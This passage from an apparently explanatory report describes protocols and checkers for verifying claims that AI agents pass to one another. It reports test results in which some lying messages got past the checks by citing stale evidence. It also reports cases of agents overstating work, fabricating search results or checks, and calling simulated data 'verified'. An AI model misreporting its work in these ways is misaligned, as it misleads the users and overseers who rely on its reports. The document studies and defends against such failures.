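B's software then labels each claim. A claim is proven if someone other than A recorded exactly what it states. It is unproven if the evidence is missing or consists only of A's own report, and failed if the evidence is invalid or doesn't show what A claims. B rejects the message if any claim fails. In Ghosh's demonstration, B accepts the $120 refund with proof of Alice's approval. When A adds that the tests passed but attaches no evidence, B marks that claim unproven. B rejects a request for $500 because it exceeds the permission.

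Approvals need extra care because agents name their own tool calls. A could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a harmless request to read a file, get Alice to approve it, and later cite the approval by that name. B therefore requires three linked records: the call A wanted to make, the service's question to Alice, and her answer. B can also check that the approval covers the current request, since Alice may have approved $5 when A now wants $50.

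### What the test found

Ghosh tested the Proof-Carrying Messages protocol on 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of the messages, 712 contained lies, such as invented events, altered records and widened permissions. The table compares the protocol with models of existing protocols.

| What the recipient checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents) | 712 |
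| The sender's signature, and whether the message is a repeat | 682 |
| Whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed payment permissions | 504 |
| All of the last three | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the existing protocols have other purposes. A payment permission, for example, contains no evidence about software tests. The third row is the most informative because it shows that a trusted log isn't enough. A sender can cite a true record that doesn't support the claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness, in which a citation and a log can both be valid but belong to a different claim.

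Proof-Carrying Messages rejected 626 lies outright and marked another 76 as unproven. The ten lies it accepted all relied on outdated evidence. In five of them, the sender cited passing tests that had since failed because the code changed. In the other five, the sender cited an outdated version of a file. A recipient can refuse records older than a set limit, but even a short limit won't catch a change made seconds ago.

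Two of the 83 honest messages were labelled "failed" because a server had answered "not found" and the system treated this as a failure to reach the server. A "failed" label therefore doesn't always mean that the claim is false.

The 1.4% acceptance rate may be optimistic, because Ghosh fixed several weaknesses in an earlier version and then tested again on mostly the same kinds of messages. The earlier version had accepted 23 of 687 lies, including six that used an approval for a smaller or different request. The test also covered only the checker, so it doesn't show what a live team would do with a claim labelled unproven. Some of Hu's safety monitors ignored a similar label.

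The checks add little overhead. A typical message with one claim takes up 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, or 7 to 13 times as much as the same request without proof, and checking it takes about a millisecond. The sender also waits about a second for the service to sign a version of the log that includes its latest records. The setup is probably the larger burden, since important tools have to run through separate programs and every recipient has to trust the signing service. Anyone who obtained that service's key could forge anything. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that the agent calls, such as a payment provider, signs the receipt instead, but this works only if that service takes part.

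### Proving origin does not prove truth

A genuine record can contain a false statement. If A fetches an order page with the wrong price, the log can prove that A contacted the server, but not that the price is right. Basu makes a similar point about cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer, because the model can run correctly and still give a false answer.

Even when an agent reports that "the tests passed", the protocol proves only that a particular command finished without an error. Some options make a test program finish successfully without running any tests, so B needs its own list of acceptable commands. Tests that do run can also miss the fault. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally,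 but the plugin hung on the next attempt. In another case, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check result came from the previous version.

These errors are common. Of 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved and 13% misreported what the agent had done or observed. A genuine test record could make an overstated claim more convincing, so the agent should claim only what the record shows, for example that the plugin started up with a stand-in program and that nobody has tried it with the real one.

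An agent can pass on faulty work without being dishonest. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by agents, classifies faulty code as an honest error if the agent saw only passing tests and reported them accurately. The recipient still gets faulty code, and better proof that the report was accurate wouldn't reveal the fault.

Proof-Carrying Messages covers only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a server, and that it wrote a file. It has no type for "the file lists a price of $120", so B would need to see the file. It also can't prove that something didn't happen, because A chooses which records to send.

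No record can settle an opinion, a forecast or a summary. If agent A tells agent B that a customer seems angry, B can check that the customer's emails exist, but whether they sound angry is a judgement. A forecast that a supplier will deliver by Friday can't be checked until Friday, although B can find out whether the supplier promised to. B can compare a summary with its source if A sends both, but still has to judge whether A left out anything important. A guardian agent should pass such statements on as the sender's judgement, with the material they are based on where possible.

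### Checking a report against the whole record

A language model that can read an agent's full log can look for overstatements that a single record wouldn't show. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, with GPT-6 Astra. It extracts the claims from a report and looks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier cases. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged about 4%. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed.

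In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents to study where errors enter longer tasks. In most runs, the error entered early, typically about a fifth of the way through. In 42% of cases, it was a bad decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, it was a fabrication, such as a search result an agent had never obtained or a check it had never carried out. Signed tool records should be most useful against fabrications.

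Fact-checking tools would help less when the task changed as it passed between agents. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different version of the task. The other agents could then report their work accurately and still answer the wrong question.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Attaching evidence to a message may therefore achieve little unless a program or a separate reviewer checks the claim against it.

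Wang and colleagues also estimated how many of the failures various checks could have reached.

| Check | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against files or services before acting | 43% |
| Recording a source for every stored fact | 38% |

Recording sources was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other check, mostly because it would have exposed fabrications. These figures are estimates, since nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and it placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in only 59% of the runs that had a human label. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often these checks would interrupt sound work.

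An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but the response never fully removed the error. The team usually changed its next step but kept the false belief behind it. A guardian that catches a false report late must therefore also find the plans and stored facts that depend on it.
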